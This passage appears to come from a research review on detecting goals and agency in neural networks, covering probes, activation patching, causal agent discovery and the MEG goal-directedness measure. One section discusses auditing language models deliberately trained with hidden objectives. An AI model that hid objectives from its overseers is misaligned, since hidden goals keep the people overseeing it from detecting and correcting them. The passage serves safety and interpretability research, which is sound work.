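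Bush concludes that the agent has partly retargetable "reflexes" but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. On this reading, the edit for gathering coal strengthens responses that already lead to coal, and the agent's goals would be dispositions. But he describes the weight results as inconclusive, because the weights might instead evaluate actions against different goals. An experiment could help decide between these readings by testing the agent where no ready-made response applies, for example when it first has to make an unfamiliar tool to reach the coal. If the weights for coal contain an evaluation, they should improve the agent's choices there too.

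### Signals of value in language models

Two studies of language models come closer to finding a stored objective. One, *The Value Axis* (2026), describes a direction in a model's activations that seems to track how well things are going. Correct code scores higher along it than corrupted code. Steering a model upwards along this direction made it backtrack less in its reasoning, and steering it downwards made it backtrack more. The researchers also trained a model to prefer certain words, and those words then scored higher, although the training did not use the direction.

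If these scores determined the model's choices, raising an option's score should make the model choose it more often. That did not happen when the researchers raised the score of an option in the user's text. The direction may track the model's own progress instead of ranking the options it is offered, or the edit may have missed the place where the model ranks them.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, shifted a model's choices by steering it towards an activation pattern for a good or bad state in connection with one of two otherwise meaningless "zones". They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it preferred. Part of the effect came through the words the model had written about each zone. But the effect remained when the model wrote everything without steering and the researchers added the pattern only to the cache, the stored results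 of earlier computation that a model uses as it continues. Stronger steering shifted the choice further. The effect was almost absent in a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and emerged during later training on preferences.

This is evidence that something like a value, attached to an option inside the model, affects which option the model picks. It does not show what rule the model uses to assign those values. In the warehouse example, this is like changing one crate's score and finding that the robot then prefers that crate. A stored objective would be the rule that gives every crate its score.

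### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a language model's actions with what probes could read from its activations. The model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal on a grid. The prompt showed each grid as text, with one token per square and the walls, the model's position and the goal marked. The model reasoned briefly and then gave one move. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes without loops.

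The model made more mistakes on larger and denser grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. In another test, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a disposition from training was interfering with the goal in the prompt.

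To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. A probe used these activations and the coordinates of one square to classify that square as the model's position, the goal, a wall, open floor or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a map. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers concluded that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly.

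The comparison doesn't establish this, because the task puts a linear probe at a disadvantage. Suppose the activations encode the goal's column linearly, as a single number g. To decide whether a square in column x could hold the goal, a probe has to check whether x − g is zero. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can only rise or fall steadily as x − g grows, so it cannot single out zero and would do badly even though g is encoded linearly. A fairer test would be to train a linear probe to predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone.

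The map was also imprecise. The non-linear probe correctly labelled the goal's square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the true location, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to decode. A second probe, which predicted ten moves at once, got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% after it.

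Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, since a move that is wrong on the real grid could be right given what the model represents. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the model's failures to a fuzzy map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

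The real grid explains the moves at least as well, however. About 87% of moves were optimal on it. From the published rates one can estimate how many moves were optimal on only one of the two maps:

| Grid size | Optimal only on the decoded map | Optimal only on the real grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | about 1% of moves | about 9% of moves |
| 15×15 | about 13% of moves | about 13% of moves |

If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should explain its moves better than the real grid does where the two disagree, but it doesn't. Some mistaken moves would also be optimal on almost any blurred copy of the grid. Researchers could estimate how many by blurring the real grid at random and checking whether the same moves are optimal on the result. The decoded map did explain more moves when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the goal and the model, but this also makes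 it easier for any move to count as optimal.

### When a probe succeeds and a patch fails

Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, on 7×7 grids. For each grid they made a second version with the goal or the model's position moved, so that no move was optimal in both versions. They kept only pairs in which the model chose well in both. Then they copied activations from one run to the other, either at the tokens for the grid or at the positions where the probes had worked. In 456 attempts, patching any one of three layers never changed the move. Patching all the layers at once changed it. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 attempts.

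According to the main text, replacing the activations at every layer worked only at the tokens for the grid or at the token immediately before the answer, though this limit does not appear in the appendix. Replacing them for the whole grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid to read, and replacing them at the last token before the answer amounts to copying the other run's answer. Neither result would depend on whether the model has a separate representation of its goal.

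Patching single layers may have failed because later tokens can still get the old location from the unpatched layers. The model could therefore be using the information even though no single patch removes it. Arghal and colleagues favour this explanation, and they cite other research in which probes could read a model's information about its users from single layers, but only edits across more layers changed its behaviour. They acknowledge that the causal link has not yet been established.

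This gap between reading and intervening limits what we can conclude about goals from the study. The model has to take in a goal marked in the prompt, like the visible buoy in the boat example, so we learn little from a probe that roughly recovers the goal's location. The patching experiments neither confirm nor rule out the more interesting claim, that the model uses the representation the probe reads to choose its moves. In the maze network, by contrast, patching the cheese channels often changed the chosen move, so the claim to have found a working target representation is much better supported there.

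A useful next experiment would be to patch increasing numbers of adjacent layers, editing only the part of the activations that encodes the goal's location. If patching a modest range of layers were enough to send the model to a square the researchers chose, that would justify calling the decoded location the model's target.

### Goals that researchers planted

In all these cases, nobody knew in advance what goal the network had, or whether it had one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by auditing a model trained to have a hidden objective. When the goal is known beforehand, researchers can check an auditor's answer and see clearly when a method has failed to find the goal.

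Researchers who train a model to have a hidden objective know only what the training was meant to instil. The model might have learned a stored objective, or a large set of responses that produce the same behaviour. An auditor who correctly names the objective has shown which goal best describes the model, and may have done so from its behaviour alone. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) introduced 56 language models with hidden behaviours and an automated investigator with various tools. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only query the model and read its replies. An audit can therefore succeed without providing any evidence about internal goals.

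The method of planting a behaviour also affects how easily researchers can find it. In the same benchmark, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained 61 small models with seven techniques and examined how readily interpretability methods could identify the behaviour. The results depended heavily on the training objective, the behaviour, the type of model and how they generated the data. Large differences remained even among models that displayed the behaviour equally strongly. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to read.

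Part of the reason may be that training damages the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two published collections of such models and found that training had often made their conversation worse and their written reasoning less natural. Measures of this damage predicted how well interpretability methods recovered the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking for damage before drawing general conclusions.

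A probe that finds a planted goal may fail to find one that arose in ordinary training. Planted goals are still useful for exposing bad methods. Researchers would learn more from them about the form a goal takes if they planted the goal in a known form. For example, they could build one network with a separate scoring module and train another to give the same responses without one.

### Whether a goal has to be inside

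In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that researchers will find goals by looking inside networks. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they also criticise behavioural measures.

One objection to treating goals as internal representations is that a goal depends partly on the environment. A mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. An astronaut might believe that she is flying to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. In such cases, the internal state doesn't settle what the goal is. The objection applies to the maze network, whose channels might track cheese or merely a small yellow shape. Editing the channels wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, but testing the network in a maze with a yellow object that isn't cheese might. Researchers should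 therefore vary the environment as well as the activations before they name a goal. The internal state is still relevant, since the mouse's representation of something yellow causes its movements.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that behaviour can be directed at an outcome without any representation of that outcome. They cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal was. A probe for specific goals might find nothing in such an animal. A researcher who equates goals with target representations would then have to conclude that it has no goals, but one looking for the causes of its behaviour would study the representation of progress.

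Their other main objection is that different systems, or even a single system, can realise the same goal in different ways, so a probe trained to recognise a goal in some networks may fail on others. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear version did better than chance, and the philosophers concluded that goals are not directly encoded.

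A very small network shows how such a probe can fail. Let it multiply its input x by a weight w and then by a second weight v, so that its output is vwx. On one task the output should have the same sign as x, and on the other the opposite sign:

| Weights w and v | Output | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6x | Same sign |
| −2 and −3 | 6x | Same sign |
| 2 and −3 | −6x | Opposite sign |
| −2 and 3 | −6x | Opposite sign |

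No weighted sum of w and v separates the first two networks from the last two, so a linear probe on the raw weights will misclassify at least one of the four. Yet anyone can identify the task by multiplying the weights or running the network once. The weights determine everything a network does, so they must contain the information needed to identify its task. In the philosophers' experiment, chance performance shows only that their probes could not extract this information from up to 1,000 examples, not that the weights lacked it.

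The experiment also differs from most of the studies it might seem to challenge. Rajcic and Søgaard describe their target as research that trains classifiers on activations, but their own probes read weights. Mini and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues each studied one trained network and compared its activations on different inputs. The weights stayed fixed, so a given channel could keep the same meaning from one maze to the next. The objection applies more strongly to a universal goal detector, which would be trained on some networks and used on others. Reading activations instead of weights would not remove the difficulty, because in the small example the intermediate value wx for the input 1 is 2 in one network and −2 in another that does the same task.

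A classification task is also a weak stand-in for a goal, because the networks don't choose actions and have no target that an experimenter could move. A stronger test would be to train many networks to navigate to movable targets, locate the target representation in each one separately, and check whether the same kind of edit redirects them all. The networks could be similar in this way even if their weights were very different. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Sokoban networks that they had trained independently, which gives some reason to expect such similarity.

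## Agency as adaptation to changed consequences

Interpretability researchers usually look for agency inside a network. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For instance, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Their definition uses causal models to make precise Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. They also described experiments for finding the agents in a system. The definition is not easy to test on trained networks, because most of the networks that interpretability researchers study are not agents by its standard.

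### The mouse and its mechanisms

In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, Kenton and colleagues call the mouse's decision D, its position X and its utility U object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable for X is p, the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go; for U it is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right; and for D it is the mouse's decision rule.

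An intervention on an object-level variable changes a single trial, while an intervention on a mechanism changes every trial, so the mouse has time to learn about it. The experimenter measures the decision rule by watching many trials after the mouse's behaviour has settled.

If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Going left gives it the remaining probability. A mouse that learns the best rule will therefore behave like this:

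| p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

Both p and q influence the rule, but an experimenter who only lowered p from 0.75 to 0.60 would have missed this, because going right would still be best. A system's failure to adapt means little unless the experimenter has tried a wide range of changes.

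The full procedure has three steps:

1. Find the arrows. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and draws an arrow if the other responds. This gives D → X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and arrows from p and q to the decision rule.
2. Separate ends from means. The experimenter makes cheese appear at random, wherever the mouse is. The mouse then stops adapting to p, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Its response to q needs no such test, because nothing in the model lies downstream of getting the cheese. However, that response should disappear if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, and it does. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from q to the decision rule "terminal".
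3. Label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. So D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither. Terminal arrows also show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

The experimenter doesn't need to examine the mouse's brain or know beforehand what it wants.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

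Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every variable correctly in a system that meets five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, which it shares with no other agent.
- Every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes.
- Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never change their rule without a reason.
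- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions by mistake.

Real systems are unlikely to choose optimally in every situation. For example, if q is 0.9 and p falls to 0.45, going left gets the cheese 54% of the time and going right 46%, and a real mouse might never notice such a small difference. The experimenter can try larger changes, but a system that adapts slowly or badly to all of them will look like one that does not adapt.

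The assumption about terminal arrows is close to the definition of an agent, so we can't use the theorem to judge whether that definition captures what people mean by agency. The theorem shows that someone who accepts the definition could, in principle, find agents by experiment.

Kenton and colleagues also give cases where the procedure fails. For example, if a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer, so that both pursue the same utility, the procedure would label them as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses the related question of when a group should count as one agent. The journal abstract of Kenton et al.'s paper, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, is more cautious than the original. It claims only that the algorithm can discover agents "given a set of variables and under certain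 assumptions".

### Rocks, thermostats and designers

A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues can therefore rule it out by experiment, without arguing that it isn't useful to describe the rock as having a goal.

A thermostat is harder to classify because it responds to its surroundings. Suppose it switches on a heater whenever the room is cold, and someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the device on in the cold. It reacts to the temperature, but its rule for reacting doesn't change, so it is not an agent either. But if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would probably have built the thermostat with a different rule. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. By the same reasoning,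 the rock together with a plumber who picked it to fit the pipe is also an agent.

In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' forum post about the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. It inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt suggested a separate category for "proper agents", agents in their own right, which would include people because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A distinction like this seems necessary, since otherwise almost anything shaped by evolution or a designer would belong to an agent.

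### Why a frozen policy usually fails the test

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. If someone changes the rewards or the effects of actions before training, training will produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the policy no longer changes when the consequences of its actions change. They conclude that the learned policy is generally not an agent.

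If someone reversed the controls of the maze network, so that choosing "left" moved it right, it would still assign the same probabilities to its moves in each maze, and would tend to move away from cheese it used to approach. The network does change its moves when the cheese is somewhere else, but its input shows where the cheese is, so it is applying a fixed rule to a new observation, like the thermostat.

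Successful retargeting doesn't show agency in this sense either. When researchers patch or steer the cheese channels, they change the network's decision rule themselves. To test for agency, they would have to leave the network alone, change what its moves lead to, and see whether its decision rule changes in response.

If agency is adaptation to changed consequences, a chess network that looks several moves ahead is no more of an agent than a thermostat, which may seem odd. Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so anyone trying to detect goal-directed behaviour should often include that process. This is reasonable as long as nobody finds the classification reassuring, because a frozen policy can competently pursue the wrong goal whether or not we call it an agent.

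The definition also limits what a study of frozen weights can confirm. A trained network, like one row of the mouse table, shows only the rule that training produced under one set of conditions. Agency depends on how that rule would differ under other conditions, which even a detailed study of one network can't establish. Researchers would have to train several networks with different consequences for their actions and compare them.

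Bush did something similar for another purpose in *Searching for Goals*, retraining copies of a game-playing agent with different rewards. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, he intervened on the mechanism for utility, and the policies responded. This only weakly supports their definition, because any working reinforcement-learning algorithm responds to changes in reward. Interpretability added the more specific finding that a small set of weights was enough to transfer the new behaviour.

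### Learning without new weights

Some models adapt while their weights stay fixed, as language models do when they learn from the prompt. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree that depends partly on speed. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

Whether learning from the prompt makes a model with frozen weights an agent depends on what counts as its policy. Suppose a language model repeatedly chooses between two buttons and sees the results in its prompt. The first button pays out 80% of the time and the second 30%, and the model comes to prefer the first. In a new run, the experimenter swaps the payout rates, and the model comes to prefer the second.

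We can describe the model's policy as the rule that maps its whole prompt to a button, which never changes, or as the way it chooses once it has had time to learn, which depends on the payouts. Kenton and colleagues use the second description when they analyse a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. They leave its earlier choices and rewards out of the final graph, so the effect of past experience appears as an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. If we treat the language model the same way, it is an agent in this task, even though its weights are frozen.

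*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) raises the same problem about people. If a person's memory is an input to their decisions, their policy may already include how to use it and may hardly change as they learn. People would then barely qualify as agents, although Kenton and colleagues treat them as the clearest example. Kenton and colleagues also say that it is easy to tell people about changed consequences in ordinary language, and one can tell a language model in the same way. It would be inconsistent to count what people learn as a change of policy but treat what a model learns from its prompt as mere input. So a frozen model that learns from its context can be an agent, at least in the tasks where it does so.

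The transformer from Algorithm Distillation, which improved at new tasks with its weights fixed, is probably the closest existing evidence. It learned to do this by imitation, which matters for how easily such systems arise, but the causal definition concerns only whether the transformer adapts.

Improvement alone would not be enough for the procedure's second step. In the button task, researchers would also have to make both buttons give rewards at the same rate, then raise or lower that rate. The model's choice would no longer affect how often it was rewarded, so it would have no reason to change buttons. If it still switched whenever the rate fell, it would not be switching to get more reward.

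Interpretability could also provide evidence about agency here, using frozen weights. Researchers could look for activations that record which button has paid better and replace them with activations from a run with swapped payouts. If the model then preferred the other button, they would have found part of how it adapts. There are also theoretical reasons to expect such internal structure. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that any agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model of its environment.

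### Applications on paper

Nobody appears to have published work applying the discovery procedure to a trained network or a language model. So far, researchers have used it to analyse diagrams of systems. One of these analyses changed a conclusion about safety. Everitt and others had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, arguing that it would then have no incentive to shift users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues noticed that developers commonly fit such models to data about past users. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the data would change, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce different recommendations. The recommender's policy therefore adapts to how it influences people, which is the kind of influence Everitt and others had hoped to rule out.

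Ånestrand's thesis takes a description of how an agent learns and derives a causal graph of the agent after its learning has converged. It works through a bandit algorithm and an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them, but it doesn't train any networks. Ånestrand also warns that a learning process may settle on a rule that doesn't optimise anything, in which case it hasn't produced an agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses similar causal models to define intention and presents its definitions as applicable to reinforcement-learning systems and language agents, but these definitions don't provide a method for discovering agents.

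The computation required may be one reason for the lack of experiments. To rule out an arrow between two variables, the published procedure has to try every combination of values for all the others. With 20 variables that each take two values, that is 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations for a single pair. Asked about running time on the forum, Zachary Kenton guessed that it would grow with the square of the number of variables, though he had not considered the question in detail. The number of pairs grows that way, but his estimate leaves out the combinations tested for each pair. More efficient methods exist, but they require extra assumptions.

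Deciding which parts of a physical system are mechanisms is also a problem. Carey thought the paper's clear definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt replied that in a repeated task the object-level variables suggest a natural division. He also said the work's main value was clarifying concepts, and that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms existed. Clarifying concepts is a reasonable aim for theory, but it means the definition has not yet been tested in the experiments that would make it a good candidate for validation.

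### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a definition that can apply to a frozen system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden. The decision-maker receives signals that depend on the hidden state, and rewards that depend on that state and on its own actions. Biehl and Virgo consider machines whose output depends only on their current internal state. To interpret such a machine as an agent, someone has to specify a POMDP and assign each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

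- Updating: when a signal moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one Bayes' rule gives.
- Choice: in each internal state, the machine's output must be the best action given the assigned belief.

In their example, the machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is A and not B. Suppose m is 0, so the assigned belief is that the state is certainly B. The machine outputs an action which, according to the POMDP, changes B to A with probability 1/2. It then receives a signal that has probability 1/5 in A and 3/5 in B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should now be

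(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4.

The machine computes its next state as 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, which also gives 1/4. The interpretation fits even though nothing in the formula refers to beliefs.

Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with that of Kenton and colleagues because their own ignores how a system came about. It also ignores the system's real environment. Suppose we interpret a thermostat as believing that the room is cold and choosing to heat it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling device, the interpretation is still consistent, although the thermostat's model of the world is now wrong. A frozen network could likewise qualify as an agent without retraining. Biehl and Virgo's definition is therefore a more natural fit for interpretability, since researchers can examine internal states directly.

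But the definition excludes very little unless someone chooses the POMDP in advance. Any deterministic machine meets both conditions if the hidden state is a copy of the machine's own internal state, each assigned belief is certain and correct, and the reward is 1 whenever the machine gives the output it would give anyway. The rock also qualifies, as a machine with one state and one output. Biehl and Virgo's definition allows this because hidden states and rewards need only exist mathematically, as part of the interpretation.

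If researchers specify the hidden states and rewards before examining a network, the claim that it is an agent can be shown false. It nearly always will be, because Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal choices. They deliberately leave out approximate updating. To apply the definition to trained networks, researchers would have to say in advance how far a network's decoded beliefs may differ from the correct probabilities and how often its actions may be suboptimal.

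## Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Real mice and trained networks make mistakes, so defining goal-directedness as making optimal choices excludes almost all of these systems. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, including its mistakes.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a comparison between two explanations. An observer can describe a system as a device, by giving the rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by giving the goal it pursues. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's physics explains why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program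 AlphaGo is better described as an agent, even without the program's external search. The network alone only reacts to the board, but describing its rule would take a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

The observer gives the two explanations equal prior probability and applies Bayes' rule. If the observed behaviour has probability A under the combined agent hypotheses and B under the combined device hypotheses, the probability that the system is an agent is A/(A + B).

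Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Their devices chose each move by looking only at the previous move and the square in front. Their agents headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some chance of error at each step. The results give these approximate odds:

| Path | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
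| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy traveller gets a higher probability of being an agent than the efficient one. This makes sense because the longer and harder journey provides more evidence, but it also means that the probability does not measure how strongly a system pursues its goal. For example, someone who watched a mouse for long enough could become almost certain that it had a slight preference for cheese.

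The verdict also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. On one path the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed agents to change goals would be nearly certain that the triangle was an agent, but one who assumed a single fixed goal would be nearly certain that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe agency as relative to the observer. They also found that the distinction between agents and devices weakens if the devices include every possible computer program, because a program can itself contain a planner and a goal. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run.

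### How MEG scores a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that doesn't grow with the length of time someone watches. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random. The calculation has three steps:

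1. For each level of average utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it. Entropy is the measure of randomness.
2. From these, take the policy that best predicts the observed one.
3. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability.

Using the most random policy means assuming nothing about the system except how well it does. Because every level of utility is included, a system can count as pursuing a goal without being good at it.

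Write π for the observed policy, U for the utility function and π′ for a policy from the first step. The score is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system takes, x is what it observes, and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural.

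For example, suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.6. With a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form. They choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The best predictor of this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. Its average log probability is

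0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess scores log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best predictor is never wrong and scores 0, so the MEG is 0.69.

The same calculation gives scores for other mice:

| Behaviour | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|
| Towards the cheese 50% of the time | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
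| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| Always right, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 |

Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% adds almost as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 90%, so the score isn't proportional to success. The mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but the cheese doesn't help predict what it does, so it scores 0. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because the cheese helps predict both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a researcher could instead give negative scores to policies that do worse than chance.

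### What the score can and cannot distinguish

Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every value shouldn't change how goal-directed a mouse is. If a method fixed β at 1, though, its prediction for the mouse that always finds the cheese would score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones. MEG considers every β, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the prediction the same. More generally, multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG.

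MEG is never negative, because the policies in the first step always include the uniform one. Its maximum is the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options in each, and a policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. The maximum is log 2, or 0.69, for one choice between two options and 13.9 for ten choices with four options each, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes aren't comparable.

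If nothing a system does can affect U, its MEG for U is zero. A mouse, for example, can't be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather. Every policy then attains the same average utility, so the most random policy that attains it is the uniform one. MEG is zero because it subtracts the predictive score of a uniform guess from the score of that same uniform policy.

A researcher who doesn't know what a system wants can choose some variables, consider every utility function of them, and take the highest MEG score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the score for that state is at least as high as the score for the outcome. In their words, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps a researcher who can't wait a week, but a high score doesn't show whether a variable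 is an end or a means. If the mouse's position matters only because of the cheese, the score can be just as high for the position as for the cheese. The procedure from Kenton and colleagues, in which an experimenter makes cheese appear at random, can distinguish the end from the means.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the goal in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The goal is worth 10 points per step, the cliff −10 and any other square −1.

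In a task with many steps, the most random policies still depend on a single number, β. The algorithm raises β if the observed policy gets more utility than the model predicts and lowers it if the policy gets less, until the observed and predicted utilities match. When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square. This search can stop before it finds the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness.

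The first experiment added random moves to a good policy and measured its MEG. At the lowest rate, 0.1, MEG with respect to the true reward was 2.4. It fell to 0.20 at a rate of 0.5 and almost to zero from 0.7 upwards. Over the same rates, MEG with respect to an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. So MEG falls as a policy becomes more random, as it should.

The low value of 2.4 is surprising, since an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. The likely reason is how MEG models mistakes. Its most random policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while the added random moves were just as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else. For example, a mouse that goes the wrong way 10% of the time scores 0.37 if every trial is worth the same. If half the trials are worth ten times as much and it still goes the wrong way 10% of the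 time on both kinds, its score drops to 0.23. MEG therefore partly measures whether a system makes fewer mistakes when they matter more. That may well be part of pursuing a goal, but a researcher who sees a low score should check whether the system has a weak goal or just makes mistakes that don't fit MEG's model.

The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal to more squares, and scored an optimal policy for each version:

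| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Scores for the true reward mostly fell as the task became easier, though the last one rose slightly. When many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a policy aims at the goal. But the scores for unknown utility stayed high. The optimal policies went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policies better than the true reward did. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the true-reward score, probably because the search did not find the best utility function.

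### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard give several cases against MEG and similar measures. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every policy is equally good, so random wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit of cheese. They conclude that, without qualification, such a definition makes every agent goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence.

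The result about influence applies to this case, because the mouse's MEG for cheese is zero whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so technically all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. They are right, but this is a problem only if someone reads the score as a share of the maximum. A score of zero means that the goal doesn't help predict what the mouse does, which seems right for a grid without cheese.

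In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result about influence may not apply here. But the score is still zero, because every policy attains the same average utility. This is true even if we say the mouse's choices have effects, since they lead to different states with the same utility. The score could be positive if the utility also depended on the route to the black hole, but that would be a different goal.

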